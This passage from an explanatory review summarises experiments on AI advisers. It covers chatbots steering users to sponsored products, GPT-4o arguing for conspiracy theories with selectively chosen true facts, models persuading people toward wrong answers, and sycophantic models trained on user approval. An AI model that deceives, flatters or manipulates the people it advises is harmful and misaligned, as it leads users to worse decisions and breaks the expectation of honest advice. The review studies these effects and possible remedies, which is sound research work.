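Some newer models do no better. Maier, Sopa and colleagues tested ten models with public weights, including two Qwen models released in February and April 2026. The models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. Another model judged the answers to produce these figures, and two other judges put the average for the same answers at 65% and 71%. The rate fell to 1% when the customer asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight. That request also told the assistant how to choose, so the table may account for only part of the drop.

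*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites a further test by Wadi and Ma, in which giving a model a role biased its recommendations towards sponsors. The newest proprietary models in Wu and colleagues' study date from 2025, and developers have since released others that may behave differently.

### Why did disclosure do so little?

Two of the experiments tested whether telling people about an adviser's interest protects them. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, investors who knew of the bank's interest chose correctly 0.8 percentage points more often than users of the neutral chatbot. The margin of error is about eight points either way, so disclosure could have undone at most about a third of the damage. Salvi and colleagues' warning and "Sponsored" labels cut sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Again, the data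 are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one that cancels most of the chatbot's influence.

A rational investor would have responded much more strongly to the bank's stake. She knows that the bank gains from one of the funds, but not which one. If she assumes that the chatbot recommends whichever fund pays the bank, and that this fund is equally likely to be the better or the worse one for her, the recommendation should not change her belief about which is better. An investor who ignored the recommendation would choose the promoted fund half the time, because the researchers picked it at random. Investors in the study chose it about 77% of the time with the bank's chatbot and 76% with the neutral one.

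An investor can still use some of what the chatbot tells her, since she can check its arguments about fees. Anyone who multiplied out the two formulas would choose correctly whichever fund the chatbot promoted. But the disclosure does little to help an investor who can't do this. It gives her a reason to doubt the advice but no other way to compare the funds, and she can't correct for the bias because she doesn't know which fund it favors.

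Outside the laboratory, an investor might guess which way a bank's advice is biased. If banks usually earn more from funds with higher total fees, a bank's recommendation is a reason to suspect the fund, and an investor choosing between two funds should lean towards the other. This reasoning couldn't have helped the investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, because the bank was as likely to profit from the better fund as from the worse one.

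The readers in the book experiment knew which books the chatbot was promoting, because labels identified them. Someone who fully discounted both its praise for those books and its reservations about the rest would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, but readers chose one 55.5% of the time. Some of that difference may not be a mistake. The chatbot wrote much more about the sponsored books, and knowing more about a book can be a good reason to choose it, especially if finding out about the others takes effort.

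Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. After the experiment, the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing and let participants reconsider swapping their book for $1. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the labels. Apparently they learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels, though the experiment didn't test this directly. A label that described the chatbot's instructions might work better than one that marked the product.

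According to Greubel and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act generally requires that users be told they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves. Financial law also restricts recommendations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending a more expensive product is not in a retail customer's best interest if everything else is equal. Greubel and colleagues propose a similar test for AI advice, under which a firm could not recommend a product that pays less than another in every outcome unless it documented a reason specific to the customer.

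### Would people be as easy to steer with more at stake?

The investors in the fund experiment had very little to lose. On the paper's figures, someone who paid in 100 units per period and chose the wrong fund lost about 22 units on average, or less than 6 pence. The largest average loss, for someone who paid in the minimum of 15 units, was about 9 pence. Many investors may have decided that a plausible recommendation was good enough, whereas a person choosing a pension fund for 30 years might do the calculations. In the film-question experiments, paying people for accuracy led them to reject more wrong advice, though they still accepted most of it.

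Real decisions can also be harder. These funds differed only in two fees, which take a minute to compare, whereas real funds may also differ in trading costs and tax treatment. The investors had never seen the funds, so they had no experience or reputation to weigh against the advice. Their situation was closer to choosing a first pension than to buying a familiar brand of coffee.

It also matters whether companies will give their chatbots such instructions. Maier, Sopa and colleagues report that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. As the previous section described, OpenAI and Microsoft say that sponsors should not influence their chatbots' ordinary answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that Google uses both the question and the AI's answer to decide which advertisements to show alongside its AI summaries. Advertising of this kind is closer to the chatbot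 that only listed sponsored books first than to the one that argued for them. Listing them first had no significant effect compared with search. The large effects came when the advice itself promoted the sponsored products, which a company can arrange by adding a few lines to the chatbot's instructions.

Each experiment covered a single session, so none shows what happens when people use the same adviser for months. They might come to rely on it more, or they might notice the steering and stop using it. In the book experiment, after participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only 1.2 percentage points among search users but fell significantly in every chatbot group. People may therefore react more strongly to learning that a chatbot steered them than to learning that a search page did, but most participants didn't notice the steering until the researchers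 told them.

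## How far can AI advisers change what people believe?

An AI adviser can change people's beliefs when someone tells it to argue for a conclusion, or when it tends to agree with whoever is talking to it. An adviser told to persuade pulls everyone towards the same view, while an agreeable one may push people who disagree with each other further apart. Researchers have studied persuasion mostly on conspiracy theories and politics, and agreeableness mostly on personal decisions and quarrels.

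### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Much of this research builds on *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss conspiracy theories with GPT-4, which argued against them. The conversations reduced belief in a wide range of theories, and the effect was still there two months later.

The AI might have succeeded because it was right or because it was good at arguing. To separate the two, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also had GPT-4o argue in favour of conspiracy theories (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026). The 2,724 Americans in their three experiments each named a theory they were unsure about, rating its likelihood of being true between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.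 The table shows how many points belief moved on average.

| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was on average no more persuasive when it argued against a false theory than when it argued for it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. But very large changes were more often toward disbelief. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 8% when it argued for it.

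Telling the model to be accurate gave truth an advantage, partly because the model failed to promote a theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in them, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the rest to produce the average increase of 4.8. Roughly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 therefore came from the model failing to promote the theory, and the other half from its arguments being weaker.

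A rise of 8 points is still a lot for an adviser that said little that was false. Its claims scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 91 when it argued against a theory. It misled people by choosing which true facts to tell them. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering" and point out that fact-checkers can't easily catch it, because each claim is correct.

The restriction worked by limiting what the adviser could say, and there is little sign that listeners recognised the truth for themselves. That fits Jones and colleagues' estimate that true arguments have almost no advantage over false ones among undecided people. These participants were all undecided by design, so people with firmer views might have been harder to mislead.

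Participants also preferred the AI that promoted conspiracy theories to the one that argued against them. They rated its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and considered it no more biased. Trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people whose AI argued for a theory, compared with 0.37 among those whose AI argued against one. This may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for the theory also affirmed their judgement.

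Everyone who had heard the AI argue for a theory then learned that it had misled them, and talked to another AI that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 17.7 points, to about six points below its original level. New false beliefs are therefore easy to correct, at least when the correction comes within minutes and includes an admission of deceit. It is unknown how long the beliefs would have lasted without a correction.

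### What makes a chatbot persuasive about politics?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale, talked for nine minutes on average with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Those who talked to the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, agreed 11.8 points more than people who had no such conversation. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

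The researchers also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change to the AI | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion | 2.3 points |
| Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.4 points |

The second row applies to models with public weights. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need access to the largest models. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have worried about, added very little.

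Models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with every feature chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. Across their experiments, the average shift was 9.4 points and 16% of claims were inaccurate.

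The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since telling one model to make up information reduced its accuracy without making it more persuasive. Requiring accuracy did weaken the AI considerably in the conspiracy experiments, but most conspiracy theories have few true facts in their favour, while most political positions have plenty.

### AI against paid human persuaders

Studies have disagreed about whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context, such as the topic. Many of the human persuaders in these studies also had little reason to try hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

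Their first experiment had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for right answers. Most of them discussed the questions in a live chat with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for an answer the researchers had chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. Those who worked alone got 70.2% of questions right, and the table shows the results for the rest.

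| | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one, and both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders. It would therefore leave people better off only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time, which is almost exactly the threshold for the chatbot in the fund experiment. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans in the first, but it was better at misleading people.

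Claude's persuasive advantage over humans shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each question, almost entirely because Claude's attempts to mislead worked less often. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time until it argued against a correct answer they were sure of, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Knowing the answer to one question may have served the same purpose as the feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, although people who know more answers also have less reason to follow anyone.

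The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were far more skilled. Some had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and they chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

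| Persuader | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The result may therefore not carry over to spoken conversation, where an AI can't deliver 300 words almost instantly. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders, and a trusted friend might be more persuasive than a debating champion.

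Persuaders were more persuasive when they made more claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

Effects of this size mostly fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans* found that after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, but nobody has yet measured the effect of weekly conversations.

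### Why did a warning about political bias work?

Telling investors and readers about a chatbot's commercial interest did little to protect them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment on economic beliefs in which a warning did reduce an AI's influence. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, was told to be truthful and had three rounds of conversation to talk them out of it.

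Before the conversation, some participants read that AI systems can be biased and are not a definitive source of truth. Others read that ChatGPT's training data was biased against their political party. A stronger version of that message added facts about donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

| | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
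|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| Warning of bias against their party | 0.93 |
| Stronger warning of bias against their party | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%, while the general warning had no detectable effect.

The party warnings weakened persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief was one that the person's own party tends to hold. This doesn't fit well with a natural explanation of why they worked, which is that they told people which way the advice leaned, so people could correct for it, whereas investors who knew of a bank's interest did not know which fund it favoured. If people were correcting for that lean, a Republican who supports rent control and reads that ChatGPT leans left should find it more believable when it argues against rent control, because it is arguing against its supposed bias.

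People seem instead to have treated ChatGPT as an opponent. In the transcripts, those who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing what ChatGPT said or losing interest. They also held their opinion before the conversation began, so they had a position to argue from. The investors had neither an earlier opinion nor a party to defend, which may be why disclosure had so little effect on them.

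The warning did not make people any better at judging the advice. ChatGPT was defending the mainstream view among economists, but the share of participants who completely abandoned their mistaken belief was 34% without a warning and only 22% with the stronger one. A rival politician could use the same warning to discredit an honest adviser. The stronger warning would also protect people poorly against a dishonest adviser, because it left almost three-quarters of the AI's influence intact.

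### Advisers rewarded for approval

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. Developers train models partly on how users rate their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that support them. Training therefore pushes the adviser to seek approval, which usually requires good advice but sometimes bad. This makes a sycophantic adviser misaligned even if nobody intended it to be. Users do sometimes object. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to ChatGPT after a backlash, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy.

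Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, choosing only posts where the forum had judged against the writer. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because any disagreement with the forum on these posts counts as leniency.

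The same researchers then tested how agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows how much users of the agreeing AI differed from users of the disagreeing AI on seven-point scales.

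| | How far they felt in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel | +1.03 | −0.49 |

A friendlier tone did not change these effects, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

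The experiments don't show how much of the difference was due to flattery. For the real quarrels, the researchers told the disagreeing AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and they had no group without advice for comparison. The agreeing AI may have made people more stubborn, or the disagreeing AI may have made them more apologetic. No one established who was at fault in these quarrels, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have been right.

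Experiments reported by PsyPost suggest that sycophantic chatbots make people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones have the opposite effect. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If so, removing the validation but keeping the one-sided facts would do little to reduce a chatbot's effect on attitudes.

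In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, people who discussed a real quarrel with an AI that agreed with them trusted it more than people whose AI disagreed. They rated its competence 8% higher and its morality 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Yet the two groups described their AI as objective or fair about equally often. People who choose an adviser by how fair it seems may therefore end up with one that takes their side.

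Agreement can also do harm by leaving mistakes uncorrected. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by So, Lo and Ross in which a chatbot designed to challenge people's financial misconceptions produced a lasting change. An ordinary chatbot helped about as much as a text box asking people to reflect on why they held the belief, partly because of sycophancy, according to So. Something similar seems to have happened in the charity experiment, where ChatGPT tended to endorse people's plans and left donations almost unchanged.

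### Does agreeable advice push people further apart?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested AI advice with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, and found that it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted that the advice would push these people further apart, which is what should happen if an AI tells everyone that they are right. The AI was still sycophantic, in that it used flattering language and gave people more considerations in favour of their initial leaning than against it.

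Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a woman is inclined to accept a job abroad and expects a chatbot to give four reasons in favour for every one against. If it gives three in favour and two against, she learns that the case is weaker than she thought, even though most of the reasons supported her. A man inclined to refuse the same job could become more open to it if the chatbot supported refusal less than he expected.

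But people seem to allow for a typical amount of flattery rather than the amount they receive. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, it brought people together less. In the example, if a developer changed the chatbot to give four reasons in favour and one against, the woman would hear what she expected and stay as keen as before. She couldn't tell that the chatbot had left out a reason to refuse.

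This can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people were surer of themselves after hearing from an AI that agreed with them than from one that disagreed. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern when they compared more and less sycophantic advice. Their more hopeful result is that a sycophantic but informative AI can still moderate people's views, though a franker one would moderate them more. Views may also be harder to moderate in quarrels than in most decisions, because admitting fault threatens a person's self-image. Moving closer to people who lean the other way is not always an improvement, since one side may have been right.

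The two teams disagree more directly about how the market affects sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce it, because users prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann find that market forces are not pushing towards more of it. Cheng and colleagues' evidence on this point comes from what people said after a single encounter, and someone who later regrets acting on flattering advice may not come back.

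### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measured opinions or intentions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI also changes what people do. Models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In two experiments, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with neutral chats.

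The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, though with so few versions the true correlation could be moderate, as high as about 0.55. The correlation also compares versions of the AI rather than individuals, so it can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

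The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported a petition, but it increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. Measuring only opinions may therefore overstate how much an AI can get doubters to act, and miss its effect on people who agree but have not yet acted.

Persuasion's effects on behaviour can fade as quickly as its effects on opinions. In the fundraising experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, talking with Claude Opus 4.6 led people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while talking with professional canvassers led them to give 7 pence more. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

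Signing a petition and giving away part of a pound are small commitments, and people may be harder to persuade when an action is expensive or difficult to undo. But if AI mostly prompts people to do what they already favour, agreeable advice could affect behaviour more than its effect on opinions suggests. Someone who half wants to end a friendship may do it if an adviser simply tells her she is right. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would apologise, but did not check who did.

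## What helps people rely on AI advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong?

A remedy can reduce how much bad advice people follow simply by making them follow less advice of any kind. For example, the warning about political bias weakened ChatGPT's influence even though its arguments supported the view most economists hold. A better remedy would improve discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

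Suppose a woman and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The table shows how three remedies could change her results.

| | Right advice she follows | Wrong advice she follows | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | 60% | 54 |
| Lower reliance on all advice | 40% | 40% | 46 |
| Higher reliance on all advice | 80% | 80% | 62 |
| Better discrimination | 70% | 40% | 67 |

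Lower reliance and better discrimination both reduce the number of cases in which she follows wrong advice from 18 to 12. They would therefore look equally good in a study that measured only over-reliance, even though lower reliance leaves her with eight fewer correct decisions and better discrimination gives her 13 more. Higher reliance helps only because this AI is usually right. If it were right in 30 of the 100 cases, higher reliance would reduce her correct decisions from 46 to 38, and lower reliance would increase them to 54. She would therefore need to know how often the AI is right before choosing between higher and lower reliance.

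### Explanations

If an AI gives its reasons, people might be able to spot the bad ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the phrases that supported its answer.

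On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. They helped when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. In those two tasks, explanations seem to have made the AI's advice more convincing whether it was right or wrong.

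The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried giving people arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

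*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart showing how biased an AI was towards an ethnic group. 48 Americans made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart. They were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. They agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, not a significant difference. They found the version with the chart harder to use.

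This study could not have found people getting better at telling right advice from wrong, because nothing on the screen could help them do so. The researchers simulated the AI so that its recommendations were right half the time, and they filled the charts with random numbers.

The paper's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 points when participants worked alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. But participants made only eight decisions alone, compared with 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. Someone who was right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race would show average gaps of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect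 of the unequal numbers in a simulation before the study, but this calculation suggests the unequal numbers could explain the whole improvement.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of doing this: having people answer before they saw the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they asked. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and its errors looked like misreadings of the photograph.

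| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced how often people followed a wrong AI suggestion from 64% to 48%, but it hardly changed their overall accuracy. Their accuracy rose 19 points on questions the AI got wrong. Judging from the averages, it fell from about 72% to 67% on questions the AI got right, which were three times as common.

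Cognitive forcing helped people tell right advice from wrong, but a drawback almost cancelled the benefit. It would help more with a less accurate adviser. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had responded to it in the same way, cognitive forcing would have raised their accuracy from 40% to 47%.

Cognitive forcing may also help some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, it significantly improved decisions after wrong advice only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking.

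Answering before seeking advice gives people little protection against an AI adviser that argues back. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered before talking to the assistant, but those who never learned the right answers were still easy to mislead.

### Stated accuracy and confidence

Accuracy figures describe an adviser's overall record, unlike confidence scores, which describe a single recommendation. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. When people saw accuracy figures, they used advice from every source more, and used the more accurate sources most.

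Knowing how often an adviser is right should help people decide how far to follow it. It could have helped the ChatBench workers, who gave GPT-4o too little weight without knowing its record. But someone who knows that an adviser is right 85% of the time still can't tell from that figure which recommendations are wrong.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who studied fact-checking, found that people respond too little to AI more because they overrate their own judgement than because they underrate the AI's. Showing people only the AI's record may therefore correct the smaller mistake, so they may need to see their own record as well.

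A confidence score can help people tell right advice from wrong if the AI is right more often when it is more confident. The raw scores in Bansal and colleagues' study of reviews were unreliable, so the researchers corrected them before showing them to participants. Everyone who had AI advice also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the scores helped. Vodrahalli and colleagues improved people's answers by exaggerating the AI's confidence, but a dishonest adviser could use the same method to sell a bad fund.

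Agarwal and colleagues propose letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and leaving the uncertain ones to people who can see its prediction. They find that showing people the prediction adds almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. With this division, people no longer have to judge the AI's most confident advice, but the organisation must be sure that the AI is well calibrated and aligned.

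An algorithm can also give advice less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people tended to respond more to advice when it was scarce. This is useful if the algorithm gives advice mainly when the person is likely to be wrong. A misaligned adviser could exploit this effect by withholding advice until a recommendation was profitable.

### Making people less averse to algorithms

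Much of the research on remedies has tried to overcome algorithm aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments and found that the remedies reduced aversion modestly on average (an effect size of 0.23). Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best (g = 0.55). The most promising remedies included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

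Letting people adjust the output can help too. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* cites a 2018 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Reducing people's aversion to an algorithm helps only if the algorithm deserves more reliance. Describing a task as objective would make people more willing to accept bad algorithms as well as good ones. Other users' opinions are also a poor safeguard, since most participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment called even a manipulative assistant helpful.

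### Why people average, and what to do instead

People should sometimes override an algorithm when they have information it lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend instead to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's prediction about the same weight whether or not they have useful information of their own.

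Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The manager has no special knowledge of the first product and guesses 80, but the algorithm is right. She knows that a local festival will raise sales of the second, and correctly predicts 140. If she averages her prediction with the algorithm's for each product, she gets 90 and 120, relying on the algorithm too little for the first and too much for the second.

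Giving the algorithm a fixed weight would not solve this problem. If she always followed the algorithm, she would be right about the first product but 40 units off on the second. She should start from the algorithm's 100 each time and adjust it only for the festival.

In the first of three experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and the habit of averaging increased their errors by 20–61%. In the second, people learned which facts the algorithm used, though not how it combined them, and their errors fell by 25%. In the third, an intervention moved people away from averaging and toward adjusting the algorithm's figure only for what they alone knew, which reduced errors by 34%.

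These remedies help people tell good advice from bad by showing them where the algorithm lacks information. In Kong and colleagues' model, this means showing how much a person's evidence overlaps with the algorithm's. But adjusting the algorithm's advice only for private information is risky if the algorithm is misaligned. If a supplier's algorithm inflated every forecast by 30 units to sell more stock, a manager who averaged its forecast with their own would absorb 15 units of the inflation, while one who adjusted only for private information would absorb all 30.

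### Showing facts instead of a recommendation

An algorithm could also pick out the most important facts in each case and leave the judgement to a person. Yifan Guo and Jann Spiess proposed this in April 2026 in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*. They distinguish naive users, who take the highlighted facts at face value and make their best guess about everything else, from sophisticated users, who also consider why the algorithm chose those facts.

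Suppose a survey covers many possible faults, each present in 10% of houses, and the algorithm can show the buyer a tenth of the list. If it shows the same items for every house, the buyer learns nothing about the rest. If it shows the faults that this house has, a sophisticated buyer can conclude that the others are absent. A naive buyer still gives each of the others a 10% chance of being present, which is only slightly wrong. By the paper's formulas, the naive buyer's average squared error per fault is then 0.009, compared with almost zero for the sophisticated buyer and 0.081 when every house gets the same list.

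A display that is ideal for sophisticated users can serve naive ones badly. Suppose a house has a 50% chance of a roof fault costing £9,000 and a separate 50% chance of a wiring fault costing £1,000. An algorithm can tell the buyer about only one of them. It reports on the wiring if the house has exactly one fault, and on the roof otherwise. A sophisticated buyer takes this rule into account, so when she reads "the wiring is fine" she knows that the roof is faulty. A naive buyer ignores the rule and still thinks the roof has an even chance of being sound, so she underestimates the repairs by £4,500. If the algorithm always reported on the roof, her estimate would never be off by more than £500.

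Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive users, because sophisticated ones do at least as well with the same display and the calculations are much easier. They tested the approach with simulated buyers, using data about 1,521 homes in and around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts to show for each home cut the buyers' errors by more than half and worked better than showing all 43 available facts.

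Ten facts could lead to more accurate estimates than 43 because the algorithm had each home's value and chose the facts that would bring a naive buyer's estimate closer to it. A seller's algorithm could use the same method to raise the buyer's estimate.

Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the user have the same aims, but note that a designer with other aims would have to deceive mainly by leaving out relevant facts. That may make highlighting facts safer than giving a recommendation, because a buyer can check the age of a roof but can't check a bare "buy". In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, senders who couldn't lie were far more informative than those who could. But GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even when it had to use accurate arguments, so requiring accuracy protects people only partly. An organisation that distrusted the adviser could require it to show the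 same facts in every case. This would prevent it from choosing facts selectively, but would lose much of the benefit of highlighting.

### A chatbot that asks questions

A chatbot could instead help people reason without giving them an answer. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, gave adults in Britain and the United States imaginary decisions that tend to produce common errors of judgement. One group had no AI. A second had to message an ordinary chatbot before answering, and a third had to message one that asked questions designed to make them reflect. A fourth could use the ordinary chatbot if they wanted to. The analysis covers 3,793 people.

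The table shows how much people's answers changed in response to something that should not have mattered, so smaller numbers are better.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Reflective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticking with a worse venue because they had already paid more for it | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Abandoning the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
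| Estimating US births per day after seeing a random high or low number | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejecting a cheap subscription after the addition of a clearly inferior expensive one | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

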